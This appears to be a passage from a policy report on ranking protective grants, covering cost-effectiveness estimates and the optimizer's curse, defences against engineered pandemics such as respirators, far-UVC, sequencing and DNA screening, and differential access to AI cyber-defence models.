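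Scores can still be added if each extra point always stands for the same multiple, such as twice as good, because adding points is then equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. Such a scale needs a separate mark for "will not work at all", because even its lowest score stands for more than zero.

### Ranking by risk avoided per dollar

A funder can avoid most of these problems by estimating the quantities directly. The earlier formula for a lasting danger only needs one addition, the chance p that the project succeeds. The project then avoids a probability of about

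h × (p × e × Δ − δ),

where e is the fraction of the hazard h removed, Δ the years gained and δ the years of spillover, which count even if the project fails. Dividing by the cost gives the risk avoided per dollar.

The table applies this to three invented projects, with a hazard of 1% a year. Only C has any spillover, of 0.2 years.

| Project | Chance of success | Hazard removed | Years gained | Cost | Risk avoided (percentage points) | Risk avoided per $1 million |
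|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 30% | 3 | $50 million | 0.81 | 0.0162 |
| B | 0.6 | 20% | 4 | $30 million | 0.48 | 0.0160 |
| C | 0.2 | 70% | 5 | $100 million | 0.50 | 0.0050 |

C is the worst grant of the three, even though it is the most powerful technology and would remove more than twice as much of the hazard as A if it worked. It probably won't work, it costs twice as much, and spillover reduces the amount it would avoid from 0.7 points to 0.5. Even without spillover, it would avoid only 0.0070 points per $1 million and would still come last.

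The order of A and B is much less secure. If A gains 2.95 years instead of 3, it avoids 0.0159 points per $1 million and drops behind B. The difference is 18 days, but the estimate depends on what other funders would otherwise do several years from now, which no funder can forecast to within a month. A and B are therefore effectively tied, and C is some way behind.

All three projects guard against the same hazard, so the estimate of that hazard doesn't affect their ranking. A better estimate would help the foundation decide whether to fund any of them, but not which to fund first.

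### Choosing a set of projects

With $80 million, the foundation can fund both A and B, so it doesn't have to choose between them. With $50 million, it should choose A, which avoids 0.81 points. B would avoid 0.48 points and leave $20 million, so it is as good a choice only if the foundation can use that money to avoid another 0.33 points. With $30 million, the foundation can't afford A. A ranking per dollar is therefore a good guide when projects are small compared with the budget, but a poor one when a single project could use most of it.

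Funding both also achieves slightly less than the sum of their figures in the table. If A succeeds, it leaves 70% of the hazard. B removes a fifth of whatever remains, so it avoids 30% less in the years that both cover. If A's three years fall within B's four, and we allow for the chance that A fails, B avoids 0.38 points instead of 0.48, and the pair avoids 1.19 instead of 1.29. That lowers B to 0.0128 points per $1 million. A fourth project that avoided 0.0140 points per $1 million and didn't overlap with A should therefore take B's place, even though it ranked below B on its own.

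The overlap could be larger or smaller than this. If A and B are two kinds of mask, B may add almost nothing for people who already wear A. If A protects people indoors and B protects them on public transport, B may add its full benefit. Since A might fail, the foundation also gains more from a second project that doesn't depend on the same assumption. If people refuse to wear masks, for example, air filters can still protect them.

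Some projects work much better together. Suppose a sensor network and a system for delivering masks cost $40 million each, and each has a 70% chance of working. The sensors alone would avoid 0.1 percentage points, since an alert is little use to people with no protection. The delivery system alone would avoid 0.3 points, because the masks would often arrive late. Together they would avoid 3 points. If the foundation assesses them separately, it will expect the sensors to avoid 0.0018 points per $1 million and the delivery system 0.0053, so neither comes near A. If it funds both, they avoid 1.55 points on average, or 0.0194 per $1 million, which is better than anything in the table.

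Scoring projects one at a time overlooks combinations in which one project needs another to be useful. Before ranking, the foundation should ask what else would have to exist for each project to be useful. If nobody else is providing the missing part, the foundation should add the combination to the list as a separate candidate.

Double counting can also happen between funders. Suppose A needs the full $50 million and two foundations give half each. Both can truthfully say that A would not have happened without them, so each may claim the whole 0.81 points, which would count the avoided risk twice. They should compare the project's whole benefit with its whole cost. A funder can make the same mistake within a scorecard by giving points for both "lives saved" and "chance of success" when the estimate of lives saved already allows for failure.

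### Why the winner tends to disappoint

A funder who picks the project with the highest estimated value should expect it to do worse than estimated, even if the funder's estimates are right on average. As *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) explains, every estimate contains some error, and a project is more likely to rank first if its value has been overestimated.

Suppose three projects are equally good, and the errors in their estimates are independent with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be too high by 0.85 on average. With 30 projects, the figure is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. A longer list of candidates therefore makes the highest estimate less trustworthy, although it also gives the funder more chances to find an excellent project. Spreading the money over the top three helps only a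 little, because with 30 equally good projects the three highest estimates are still too high by about 1.7 on average.

The problem shrinks when the projects really do differ. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give these figures for three projects whose true values are evenly spaced:

| Gap between true values, in standard deviations of error | Average overestimate of the chosen project | Chance of choosing the best |
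|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The correction fixed a mistake in the original simulation that had made the problem look too small. For a gap of 1, the 2006 paper reported the average overestimate as 0.22, less than half the correct figure.

People seem to make this mistake even without doing any calculations. Tuck Today's *Curb Your Enthusiasm* (2018) describes an experiment in which people estimated the sale prices of houses. They overestimated the price of the house they chose, compared with their estimates for houses assigned to them at random. In a follow-up, people overestimated the prices of the houses they chose before choosing them, so they weren't just justifying their choice.

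The choice may still be right. As the statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the curse is that the estimate of what the choice will achieve is too optimistic. If all the estimates are equally uncertain, the project with the highest one remains the best choice. The foundation should promise its trustees less and check that the project would be worth its cost even at a lower value.

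Picking the project with the highest estimate can go wrong when some estimates are much more uncertain than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a funder choosing between 30 charitable projects whose true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per $1 million. The error in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 for half the projects, which titotal calls grounded, and 200 for the other half, the speculative ones. The speculative projects were no better on average, but one of them had the highest estimate 93% of the time. Always funding the top-ranked grounded project would have saved nearly twice as many lives as always funding the top-ranked speculative one.

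### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence, and combine it with what the funder would have expected of such a project before analysing it. The adjusted estimate is

w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior expectation,

where the weight is

w = 1 ÷ [1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true values)²].

In titotal's example, this correction gives estimates a weight of 0.8 for grounded projects and 0.2 for speculative ones. If the prior expectation is zero, a speculative project needs an estimate four times as high as a grounded one to rank equally. With the correction, the simulated funder picked a grounded project about 90% of the time and chose correctly between the two kinds about 75% of the time, up from about 30%.

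The correction makes A's estimate nearly twice B's, though the two were almost equal before. Suppose a typical protective project avoids 0.005 points per $1 million, and true values vary around that with a standard deviation of 0.005. The estimate for A comes from field trials and has an error of 0.0025, while the estimate for B is mostly guesswork and has an error of 0.010. The weights on the estimates are again 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. A's estimate falls from 0.0162 to 0.0140, and B's from 0.0160 to 0.0072.

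This correction depends heavily on numbers that are hard to know. A funder observes only the spread of its own estimates, which includes their errors, and never the spread of true values. titotal lists other difficulties. Projects often share an error, which weakens the optimiser's curse because a mistake that raises every estimate equally doesn't change which is highest. If a few projects are vastly better than the rest, the funder may wrongly dismiss one of them as a fluke. And if reviewers have already examined the leading projects closely, they will have removed some of the error, so the full correction would be too large.

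GiveWell, which ranks charities largely by estimated cost-effectiveness, doesn't make a general correction for the curse, arguing that its close scrutiny of leading charities already reduces the problem. It does correct some individual estimates. For example, it multiplies the benefit of treating children for intestinal worms by 0.13, because the evidence for higher incomes later in life comes almost entirely from a single experiment. titotal isn't fully persuaded, because two charities can receive equal scrutiny and still have very different uncertainty. That objection seems right, and it is stronger for pandemic defence, where there is often no experiment to scrutinise.

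The best correction also depends on its purpose. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on choosing between options tested in randomised experiments, distinguishes between estimating the winner's value accurately and minimising regret, the loss from failing to pick the best option. A foundation cares about accuracy when it reports to its trustees, but about minimising regret when it decides where to send the money.

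For most funders, a rough correction is enough. They can group estimates by whether they are based on trials, comparable projects or argument, and reduce each group by more than the one before. They should set these reductions before seeing the scores, or they will be tempted to reduce a favourite project's score too little.

### Ranges and false precision

A figure such as 0.0162 suggests a measurement accurate to three significant digits. Giving a range for each input shows the uncertainty. If A removes 20% to 40% of the hazard and gains two to four years, it avoids 0.007 to 0.029 points per $1 million. If B removes 10% to 30% and gains two to six years, it avoids 0.004 to 0.036. These ranges are wider than they need to be, since the inputs are unlikely to all be at their lowest at once, but they show that a difference in the fourth decimal place is not a good reason to choose one project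 over the other.

Stating the chance that one project is better than another is even more useful. Suppose each estimate in the table has a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of 1.65 of the truth, and the errors are independent. Then the chance that A is better than B is about 51%, and the chance that A is better than C is about 95%. Estimates this rough are little help in choosing between A and B, but they are reliable enough to justify choosing A over C.

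Totals can hide gaps as well as errors. The Centre for Future Generations' figure of 220,000 lives saved a year comes mainly from preventing pandemics. The Centre didn't estimate the lives saved by its technologies for defence, climate or AI security because the uncertainty was too great. It says so and calls the totals indicative, but a reader who ranked the four fields by lives saved would put biosecurity first only because the other three had no estimates. The foundation should leave missing estimates blank or give a very wide range, and make sure its spreadsheet never counts them as zero.

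### Paying to find out more

Further research is worth paying for only if it could change the decision. Suppose the foundation has $50 million, which it can spend on A or on other projects as good as B. A is expected to avoid 0.81 points and the others 0.80. If A is equally likely to gain one year or five, it will avoid either 0.27 points or 1.35. If a study could show in advance which it will be, the foundation could choose A if the answer was five years and the other projects if it was one. It would then avoid 1.08 points on average, instead of 0.81. At B's rate of 0.80 points per $50 million, that improvement is worth about $17 million.

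If A would gain either 2.9 or 3.1 years, the same kind of study is worth only about $500,000. C's chance of success would have to be above 51% for C to match B, so if every adviser puts it between 10% and 30%, the foundation doesn't need a more exact estimate. Research is most useful when projects have similar scores and people know little about them.

Asking several people for separate estimates is often the cheapest research available. They should write down their numbers before discussing them, because the first confident speaker can otherwise sway the others. If B's estimate has an error of 0.010, averaging four independent estimates of that quality halves the error to 0.005. The weight on the estimate then rises from 0.2 to 0.5, and B's adjusted value from 0.0072 to 0.0105 points per $1 million, assuming the average is still 0.0160. If all four people rely on the same report, averaging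 will reduce the error much less.

Paying in stages can change the ranking. Suppose C starts with a $10 million pilot, included in its $100 million cost, that reveals whether the technology works, and that only the full project causes spillover. The foundation pays the other $90 million only if the pilot succeeds, which has a 20% chance, so the expected cost is $28 million. C then avoids 0.66 points on average, or 0.0236 per $1 million, which moves it from last place to first.

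C would be less cost-effective with a less reliable pilot. If the pilot also passed a quarter of the versions that don't work, the foundation would go on to the full project 40% of the time. The expected cost would be $46 million, and C would avoid 0.62 points, or 0.0135 per $1 million, slightly less than A or B. So before ranking a long shot, the foundation should ask the team what the cheapest experiment that could prove the idea wrong is, and how often it would miss a failure.

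## Which defences against engineered pandemics should come first?

A stockpile of reusable respirators for essential workers is probably the best first purchase for a foundation that wants to protect people within a few years. The evidence for respirators is much weaker than the evidence for vaccines, but respirators already exist, an attacker can do little to get round them, and few other funders are paying for them.

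### How serious is the threat?

Nobody knows how likely an engineered pandemic is. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), Kevin Esvelt, a biotechnologist at MIT, estimated that perhaps 30,000 people with doctorates had the skills to assemble a virus from published instructions. He wrote that they still lacked a suitable virus, because scientists had not yet credibly identified one that would start a new pandemic. He feared that well-meaning researchers would find such viruses and publish a list.

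His estimate is a count of people with the right qualifications, so we can infer little from it about how many of them could do the work alone, and nothing about how many would want to. The best experiment on a related question, whether AI lets amateurs do this kind of work, is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models without the usual safety classifiers. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

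That is mildly reassuring, but so few people finished that the trial can't rule out a large effect. The success rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.6 times the rate without it. People with AI also got further through almost every intermediate step. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, though the range again included no effect. They warn against treating the result as a worst case, and today's models are more capable than those of mid-2025. But the participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder.

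Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without, so a funder should be wary of expert guesses about this danger, whether high or low. The size of the danger has little effect on how the five candidates compare, but the type of attacker matters more. For example, a vaccine developer would find it much easier to counter an amateur who copies a known virus than a skilled team that can alter one.

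### Why some analysts want defences that work against any pathogen

Moulange summarises RAND's case that biology favours attackers. Pathogens spread by themselves, while people have to make and deliver every dose of vaccine. A vial of a dangerous pathogen costs far less than billions of doses. An attacker can choose from more than 1,500 known human pathogens and can keep trying after a failure. Defenders' only advantages are that they have more money and can mostly work in the open.

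Physical barriers take away the advantage an attacker gains by choosing the pathogen. *Concrete Biosecurity Projects* (Snyder-Beattie and Alley, 2022) describes protective equipment as "defensively stable", because altering a pathogen's biology might well defeat a drug but wouldn't easily get the pathogen through a filter. Governments can also buy the equipment before the threat is known. *The four pillars*, a later plan from Andrew Snyder-Beattie's team at Coefficient Giving, adds a reason to concentrate on airborne spread. Rich countries have largely controlled waterborne diseases but still suffer respiratory pandemics.

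The other argument is that vaccines may arrive too late. Esvelt accepts that researchers can design a genetic vaccine within a day of sequencing a virus, but testing, manufacturing and distributing it take far longer. Governments have adopted a goal of 100 days. The Omicron variant of Covid-19 infected about a quarter of people in the United States and as much as half of those in Europe within 100 days of scientists in South Africa sequencing it.

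If infections double every three days and nothing slows them, one case becomes 8.6 billion in 99 days. If masks and cleaner air stretch the doubling time to six days, one case becomes about 93,000 in the same period. These figures aren't forecasts, because real epidemics slow down as they run out of people to infect. But they suggest that barriers are most useful for gaining time for a vaccine, so the two are much less like rivals than the debate implies.

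### The case for vaccines

Vaccines have much stronger evidence than the other four candidates. In Pfizer's 2020 trial of about 43,000 people, 8 vaccinated people developed Covid-19, compared with 162 people given a placebo, a reduction of 95%.

Vaccines also save lives in ordinary years, as the pneumococcal vaccines have, whereas a stockpiled respirator saves nobody until there is an outbreak. Vaccines can also end an emergency. *The four pillars* keeps medical countermeasures as its fourth pillar for this reason, since people can't shelter at home for ever.

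The main objection to broad vaccines, which work against a whole family of viruses, is that an attacker could engineer a virus to evade them. Esvelt thinks that even extremists could do this if they were unusually competent. Most participants in the trial of novices never finished the basic sequence, which gives some reason to doubt that amateurs could, but states and experienced virologists plausibly could. So broad vaccines are worth more than Esvelt allows if the likely attacker would copy a known virus. They would also help against natural outbreaks.

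For a small funder, the problem with vaccines is that large funders already support them. More than two-thirds of the money requested for the American Pandemic Preparedness Plan was for biomedicine, according to Esvelt, and the request came after billions had been spent on Operation Warp Speed. A foundation's $20 million would probably speed up a vaccine very little unless it paid for something the large funders had neglected, such as trials designed and approved in advance so that they can start as soon as an outbreak does.

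Some of the research is also risky. Snyder-Beattie and Alley weren't ready to recommend medical countermeasures as a general focus for large projects, partly because platforms that use viruses to deliver a treatment may advance virus engineering. This risk is a reason to choose carefully among vaccine projects rather than avoid them all.

### Respirators for essential workers

An elastomeric respirator has a flexible, reusable facepiece and replaceable filters. Its *protection factor* is the concentration of particles outside the mask divided by the concentration inside, so a factor of 100 means that 1% get through. *The four pillars* gives these rough figures:

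| Equipment | Protection factor | Price per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | Under 10 | $0.05–0.10 |
| Disposable N95 | 10–100 | $0.50–1 |
| Elastomeric respirator | 100 to over 1,000 | $20–80 |
| Powered respirator, which blows filtered air to the wearer | About 10,000 | $600–2,500 |

If two people both wear respirators that have a protection factor of 100 and also filter exhaled air, their combined protection factor is 10,000. Older elastomeric models let exhaled air out unfiltered, but some newer ones filter it.

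These figures measure particles rather than infections, and they assume that people keep the mask on. Someone who wears a respirator with a factor of 100 but removes it for 5% of their exposure gets an overall factor of only about 17. A powered respirator a hundred times as effective, removed just as often, would raise that to about 20. Beyond a factor of about 100, making a respirator comfortable enough to keep on therefore helps much more than improving its filtration. The best randomised evidence on masks in daily life also suggests that inconsistent wearing limits protection. When Jason Abaluck and colleagues promoted ordinary masks in Bangladeshi villages during the Covid-19 pandemic, proper wearing rose from 13% to 42% and confirmed symptomatic infections fell by only about a tenth. People would presumably wear masks more consistently if infection were usually fatal, but nobody has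 tested that.

In 2022, Esvelt wanted someone to design much better equipment, as did Snyder-Beattie and Alley. The later plan relies instead on a product already on sale, which is sensible because it avoids waiting for an invention. But its budget looks optimistic. It would stockpile 30 million respirators for less than $500 million, or under $17 each. *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo for the incoming 2025 administration, gives the usual price as $20 to $40. At that price the stockpile would cost $600 million to $1.2 billion, unless a bulk order brought the price down.

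Even so, it would be good value compared with the existing stockpile. As of 2022, the US national stockpile held about 540 million disposable N95s for roughly 50 million essential workers, which would last less than 11 days if each worker used one a day. An equivalent supply of elastomeric respirators would take up about 1.5% of the warehouse space. The facepieces often last ten years in storage and the filters about five, so the buyer has to budget for replacements.

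The Federation of American Scientists estimates that respirators cost an employer about $3 a year per critical worker, and that an infected employee costs up to $340 a day. It also cites historical extrapolations that put the chance of another pandemic in the next 20 years at 4% to 11% or more. With that chance spread evenly over the years, and without counting any lives saved, the respirators pay for themselves if they prevent an average of 1.6 to 4.4 days of illness per worker in a pandemic.

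Foundations can buy respirators themselves, but governments can get many more people to keep them. The memo proposes that US agencies require organisations that take federal preparedness money to keep one respirator for each critical worker. It also identifies an obstacle that would be cheaper to remove, which is that employers who hand out these respirators normally have to run a full protection programme, often including medical evaluations. The workplace regulator could announce now when it would relax that rule, which might save as much time as building a new factory. Internationally, the National Academy of Medicine's *Closing the Deal* (2025) recommends supporting at least one manufacturing hub for protective equipment in each region, with a regional stockpile that includes elastomeric respirators.

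Respirators are of very little use to an attacker, but Snyder-Beattie and Alley worry that a rival might see a purchase of 100 million protective suits as preparation for biological war. They suggest that the manufacturer sell the equipment worldwide.

### Cleaner indoor air

Filters trap airborne particles, and ultraviolet light inactivates viruses and bacteria. Conventional germicidal light can harm skin and eyes, so installers point it at the ceiling. Far-UVC, which has a shorter wavelength, barely penetrates the outer layers of the skin and eyes, so it may be safe to shine on people. According to the registration of a care-home trial, *Far-UVC Light Devices in Long-term Care Facilities to Reduce Infections (UVCinLTCs)*, preliminary laboratory data suggest that far-UVC at permitted levels can inactivate more than 95% of airborne H1N1 influenza virus, and that it inactivates 90% of human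 coronaviruses in eight minutes.

Trials with people have been much less impressive. Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) divided four Australian care homes into zones and switched ceiling-directed UV lights in the common areas on and off (*Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*). ASCP's *Germicidal UV Lights In Common Areas Of Long-Term Elder Care Facilities* (2025) reports 3.81 infections per zone in each six-week cycle with the lights on and 4.17 with them off. That is about 9% fewer infections, but the interval in the review *Environmental Disinfection in Long-Term Care Facilities* runs from 26% fewer to 9% more. A secondary analysis of the whole study found a statistically significant reduction of 12.2%, but it deserves less weight because the researchers chose it after the fact.

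Filters did no better in a British randomised trial that compared 48 care homes with air purifiers to 47 without. CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?* reports that the researchers found no evidence of fewer winter respiratory infections, though the answer given in its headline is "Only if they're used properly". *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* describes a six-month non-randomised trial in which homes with far-UVC lights had fewer infections that needed hospital treatment. But the association was weaker in homes that also had lights in residents' rooms, which is the opposite of what we'd expect if the lights prevented infections.

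These results don't refute the laboratory work. If 30% of infections happen in common rooms and the lights prevent 40% of those, total infections fall by only 12%, which a small trial could easily miss. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* describes a better test under way in France, with 848 devices in 12 nursing homes. Some devices have hidden filters that block the light, so nobody can tell which are active. The trial's second period was due to end in April 2026.

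Far-UVC is also expensive. In 2022, Esvelt estimated that it cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year per 100 square metres, and that common infectious diseases cost the US economy about $2,000 a year per worker. If ten people work in that space, cutting the cost of disease by 12% would save about $2,400 a year, so the price of far-UVC would have to fall by at least three-quarters before the lights saved employers money.

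The foundation should therefore fund evidence before installation. One good target is research on the safe dose of far-UVC. Esvelt reports that two safety bodies set daily limits that differ about twentyfold, and studies that resolved the difference could help every manufacturer. Cleaner air has almost no potential for misuse and needs no daily effort from occupants, so strong trial results would move it close to the top of the list.

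### Early detection by sequencing

Most tests look for a known pathogen. *Metagenomic sequencing* reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as airport wastewater, and software can then look for any sequence that is becoming exponentially more common over time. This matters most for a pathogen that spreads for a long time without obvious symptoms, as HIV did. If a pathogen makes people severely ill within days, doctors may notice it almost as soon as sequencing would detect it.

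*The four pillars* sets the goal of recognising any new pathogen a month before it has infected most of the world. If infections double every three days, they grow by a factor of about 1,000 in a month (ten doublings), so detection has to happen when roughly 0.1% of people have been infected.

Snyder-Beattie and Alley suggested that sampling even 100 random travellers a day could make a big difference in some scenarios. With the same doubling time, this would have about a 38% chance of sampling an infected person by the time 0.1% of people are infected, and a 99% chance by the time 1% are. Raising the 38% to 95% would take about 620 samples a day. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that analysts could recognise the threat from one infected sample.

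The evidence and the budgets here are all calculations like this one. Snyder-Beattie and Alley estimated less than $50 million a year for their small programme, and the later plan allows up to about $100 million. Health agencies and airports also have to cooperate, and somebody has to be ready to act on an alert.

### Screening DNA orders

DNA synthesis screening is meant to prevent attacks. Esvelt estimated that secure and universal screening could cut unauthorised access more than a hundredfold. That figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, and he co-founded a foundation that develops such screening. It also depends on every supplier screening its orders. If companies with 80% of the market screen every order perfectly, they stop 80% of attackers who choose a supplier at random, but hardly any who look for one that doesn't screen.

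Nobody knows how well existing safeguards work. *10 big projects for reducing bio x risk*, a list by a Coefficient Giving staff member, says that one-off audits have found worrying holes, but that almost nobody tests DNA suppliers and AI companies continuously. It proposes a permanent team to do so by mid-2027. This looks like an excellent small grant, since the team would need discretion more than expensive equipment. Legislators could use its results to judge whether a screening law was working, but governments would still have to make screening compulsory.

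### Information hazards

An *information hazard* is true information that could cause harm if it spread. Defensive research can create one. A ranked list of dangerous viruses might help vaccine developers decide where to start, but it would also help an attacker choose one. Esvelt expects programmes that look for pandemic-capable viruses to cause a hundred times as many deaths as they prevent. That figure depends on the chance of misuse, which nobody can measure, but it is plausible that the programmes would do more harm than good, because most animal viruses will never spread to people. Jonas Sandbrink adds that even work to prevent misuse can draw attention to the things people fear.

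Too much secrecy can also do harm by keeping capable people out of the field and preventing outsiders from finding mistakes. The foundation can avoid much of this dilemma by asking what a team would have to discover. A respirator designer needs to know the size of airborne particles, which is public knowledge. A vaccine team may need to learn how a virus could escape immunity, so its grant should require a review of the findings before publication.

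### What funders and companies have backed

Coefficient Giving's biosecurity programme, formerly part of Open Philanthropy, has given out hundreds of millions of dollars, according to an interview by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. One of its grantees, ProEquip, is working towards a stockpile of protective equipment for essential workers in the United States. *10 big projects for reducing bio x risk* recommends extending this work to other countries. This is good advice for a second funder, because a grant there is less likely to pay for something that would have happened anyway. By the list's count, only about 160 people work full-time on the most extreme biological risks.

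AI companies have concentrated on giving defenders better tools. In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research (*Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, 2026). The next month, it announced Rosalind Biodefense, which gives approved developers free use of the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* lists the first partners, including Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens DNA orders by what a sequence does. OpenAI also gave access to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and to CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccines against epidemics.

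This is differential access in practice, and it partly addresses Moulange's complaint that many people working on pandemic preparedness had received no special access from any major AI company. OpenAI's announcement describes what partners hope to do but includes no trial results, so it is too early to say how many months the programme gains. It may help most with screening and vaccine design. A better model won't fix the shortage of respirators, which is mainly due to a lack of buyers.

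### An order for the foundation

For this foundation, a stockpile of respirators comes first, ideally in a country where nobody else is buying them, along with a plan to deliver them within days. Continuous testing of DNA screening comes second because it costs little and could expose a serious gap. Sequencing comes third, but ranks higher if the stockpile exists, because each makes the other more useful. Trials of air cleaning are worth funding now, and installation later if the trials succeed. Vaccines come last only because governments already spend so much on them. A government choosing for a whole country should put them at or near the top.

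In the table, (J) marks cells that rest mainly on judgement.

| Criterion | Respirators | Cleaner air | Sequencing | DNA screening | Vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best evidence | At least 99% of particles blocked when worn properly | 9% fewer infections with UV, not statistically significant | Calculations only (J) | Estimate of 100-fold less access (J) | 95% fewer Covid-19 cases in a randomised trial |
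| Works against an unknown pathogen | Yes, if airborne (J) | Yes, if airborne (J) | Yes (J) | Partly (J) | Only if broad or very fast (J) |
| Cost | $20–40 each | $10,000–20,000 a year per 100 m² for far-UVC in 2022 | Up to about $100 million a year (J) | Low for governments, higher for companies (J) | Billions of dollars for a rapid national programme |
| Readiness | On sale | Filters on sale; far-UVC needs more safety studies | Early programmes | In use, with gaps | Available for some known viruses; months for a new one |
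| Who must act | Employers, governments, funders | Building owners | Health agencies, airports | DNA companies, legislators | Companies, regulators, governments |
| Potential for misuse | Very low (J) | Very low (J) | Low (J) | Low if threat lists stay private (J) | Moderate for some research (J) |
| Time a foundation could gain | Years (J) | Years, if trials succeed (J) | A year or more (J) | A year or more (J) | Months at most (J) |
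| Order for this foundation | 1 (J) | 4 (J) | 3 (J) | 2 (J) | 5 (J) |

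## Which AI and cyber defences should come first?

AI is harder to classify as protective or dangerous than masks or vaccines are, because defenders and attackers can use the same model for nearly the same job. A model that searches a program for flaws helps both the company that wants to fix them and the criminal who wants to break in. Konkel and DiMolfetta (2026) report in *NATO cyberdefense spending rises 10X as AI threats grow, official says* that intruders used AI in recent attacks on US and Canadian systems, while NATO's defenders use it to look for weaknesses in their own systems.

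Even a security patch can help attackers, because anyone can compare the corrected code with the old version to find the flaw. According to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026), Google has found at least one hacking operation that turns newly released patches into working attacks without human involvement. Anyone who hasn't installed such a patch is in more danger than before its release.

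Whether a flaw-finding tool protects people therefore depends on who gets it first and how quickly they can act on what they find.

### Which AI applications to speed up

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, recommends speeding up particular applications of AI instead of waiting for the market to produce them. Some, such as AI forecasters and fact-checkers, would help people judge situations better. Others would help rivals cooperate, for example by finding a deal that suits both sides or checking that both keep to a treaty. The rest target specific dangers and include automated safety research, better information security and systems that detect new pathogens.

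Forethought describes four ways to get such a tool built and used sooner. A funder can collect the data a model needs to learn the task and tests of how well it does. It can build scaffolding, software that lets an existing model use other tools and work in steps. It can persuade AI companies or governments to reserve computing power for the application. Or it can remove obstacles unrelated to AI, such as a confusing interface or users' lack of trust in the product.

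Forethought expects to speed up tools that companies already want to sell by only weeks or months, but tools with a weaker market by many months or even years. Even a small speed-up can matter when AI is improving quickly. If a dangerous capability will arrive in month 12 and the matching defence in month 14, speeding up the defence by three months means it arrives in month 11, before the danger.

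On this basis, Forethought suggests that around 30% of people working on existential risk should already focus on such tools. That number is a judgement, and the case for the four methods rests mostly on argument rather than on examples of tools that people have sped up. Forethought also warns that tools for better coordination could help a small clique take power, and that tools for making binding commitments could help people extort others.

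All this might speed up AI in general, a worry Forethought discusses in an appendix. Its main argument suggests part of an answer, because most of the proposed work adapts existing models to one task. A collection of failed negotiations, for example, would do little to make the next model more powerful. Reserving computing power for defensive work may even slow dangerous work, since the same chips can't do both at once. Scaffolding is more of a concern, because software that helps a model do safety research may help it do other research just as well.

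By the earlier spillover formula, a small acceleration of AI can cancel a defensive tool's benefit. Suppose a tool removes 10% of the hazard from advanced AI and arrives six months early. The project does more harm than good if it also brings the danger forward by more than 0.6 months, or about 18 days. The foundation should therefore prefer data, tests and interfaces that are useless outside the protective task.

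### Giving defenders access first

When attackers and defenders want the same model, its developer can give it to defenders first. The main guide to this strategy, called differential access, is *Asymmetry by Design*, a 2025 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). It describes three approaches, with tighter restrictions for models with more dangerous cyber abilities.

| Approach | Risk from the model's abilities | Who gets access |
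|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower | Everyone, with active help for important defenders |
| Manage access | Medium | A controlled group, with priority for certain defenders |
| Deny by default | Higher | Selected defenders only |

Even the strictest approach differs from withholding the model, because some defenders get access. Anthropic's Project Glasswing began close to this approach, giving an unreleased model to a short list of partners. OpenAI's Daybreak programme has several tiers and reserves its most capable cyber model for specialised work. OpenAI said in a post quoted by CyberScoop that it doesn't think it practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

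Somebody still has to decide who counts as a defender, and the early results are uneven. Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités* reports that ENISA, the European Union's cyber security agency, needed months to get access to OpenAI's models. But Max Justicz, an engineer with a hobbyist's interest in security, told Fernholz in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* that he joined one Daybreak tier by uploading a photo of his driving licence. Within two hours, he found a severe flaw in software used by Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. This helped Ubuntu's users, but it also suggests that an attacker whose licence raised no concerns could have found the flaw the same way.

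Restrictions also hinder defenders. Some security professionals complain to Fernholz that they have to work within the limits, while criminals can download open-weight models, which anyone can run, and strip out the safeguards. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* calls the companies' programmes important but limited in scope, and calls for a federal programme to extend them. The limited scope matters because defenders benefit from a head start only through the work they finish before attackers catch up.

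### What the two programmes found

Anthropic (2026) launched Project Glasswing on 7 April with Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and others, who used its Claude Mythos Preview model to search their own software for flaws. Six weeks later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older model two versions earlier.

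Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects for flaws. Security specialists checked 1,752 of the findings that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were both real and of high or critical severity. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that the company was asking people to trust it without details.

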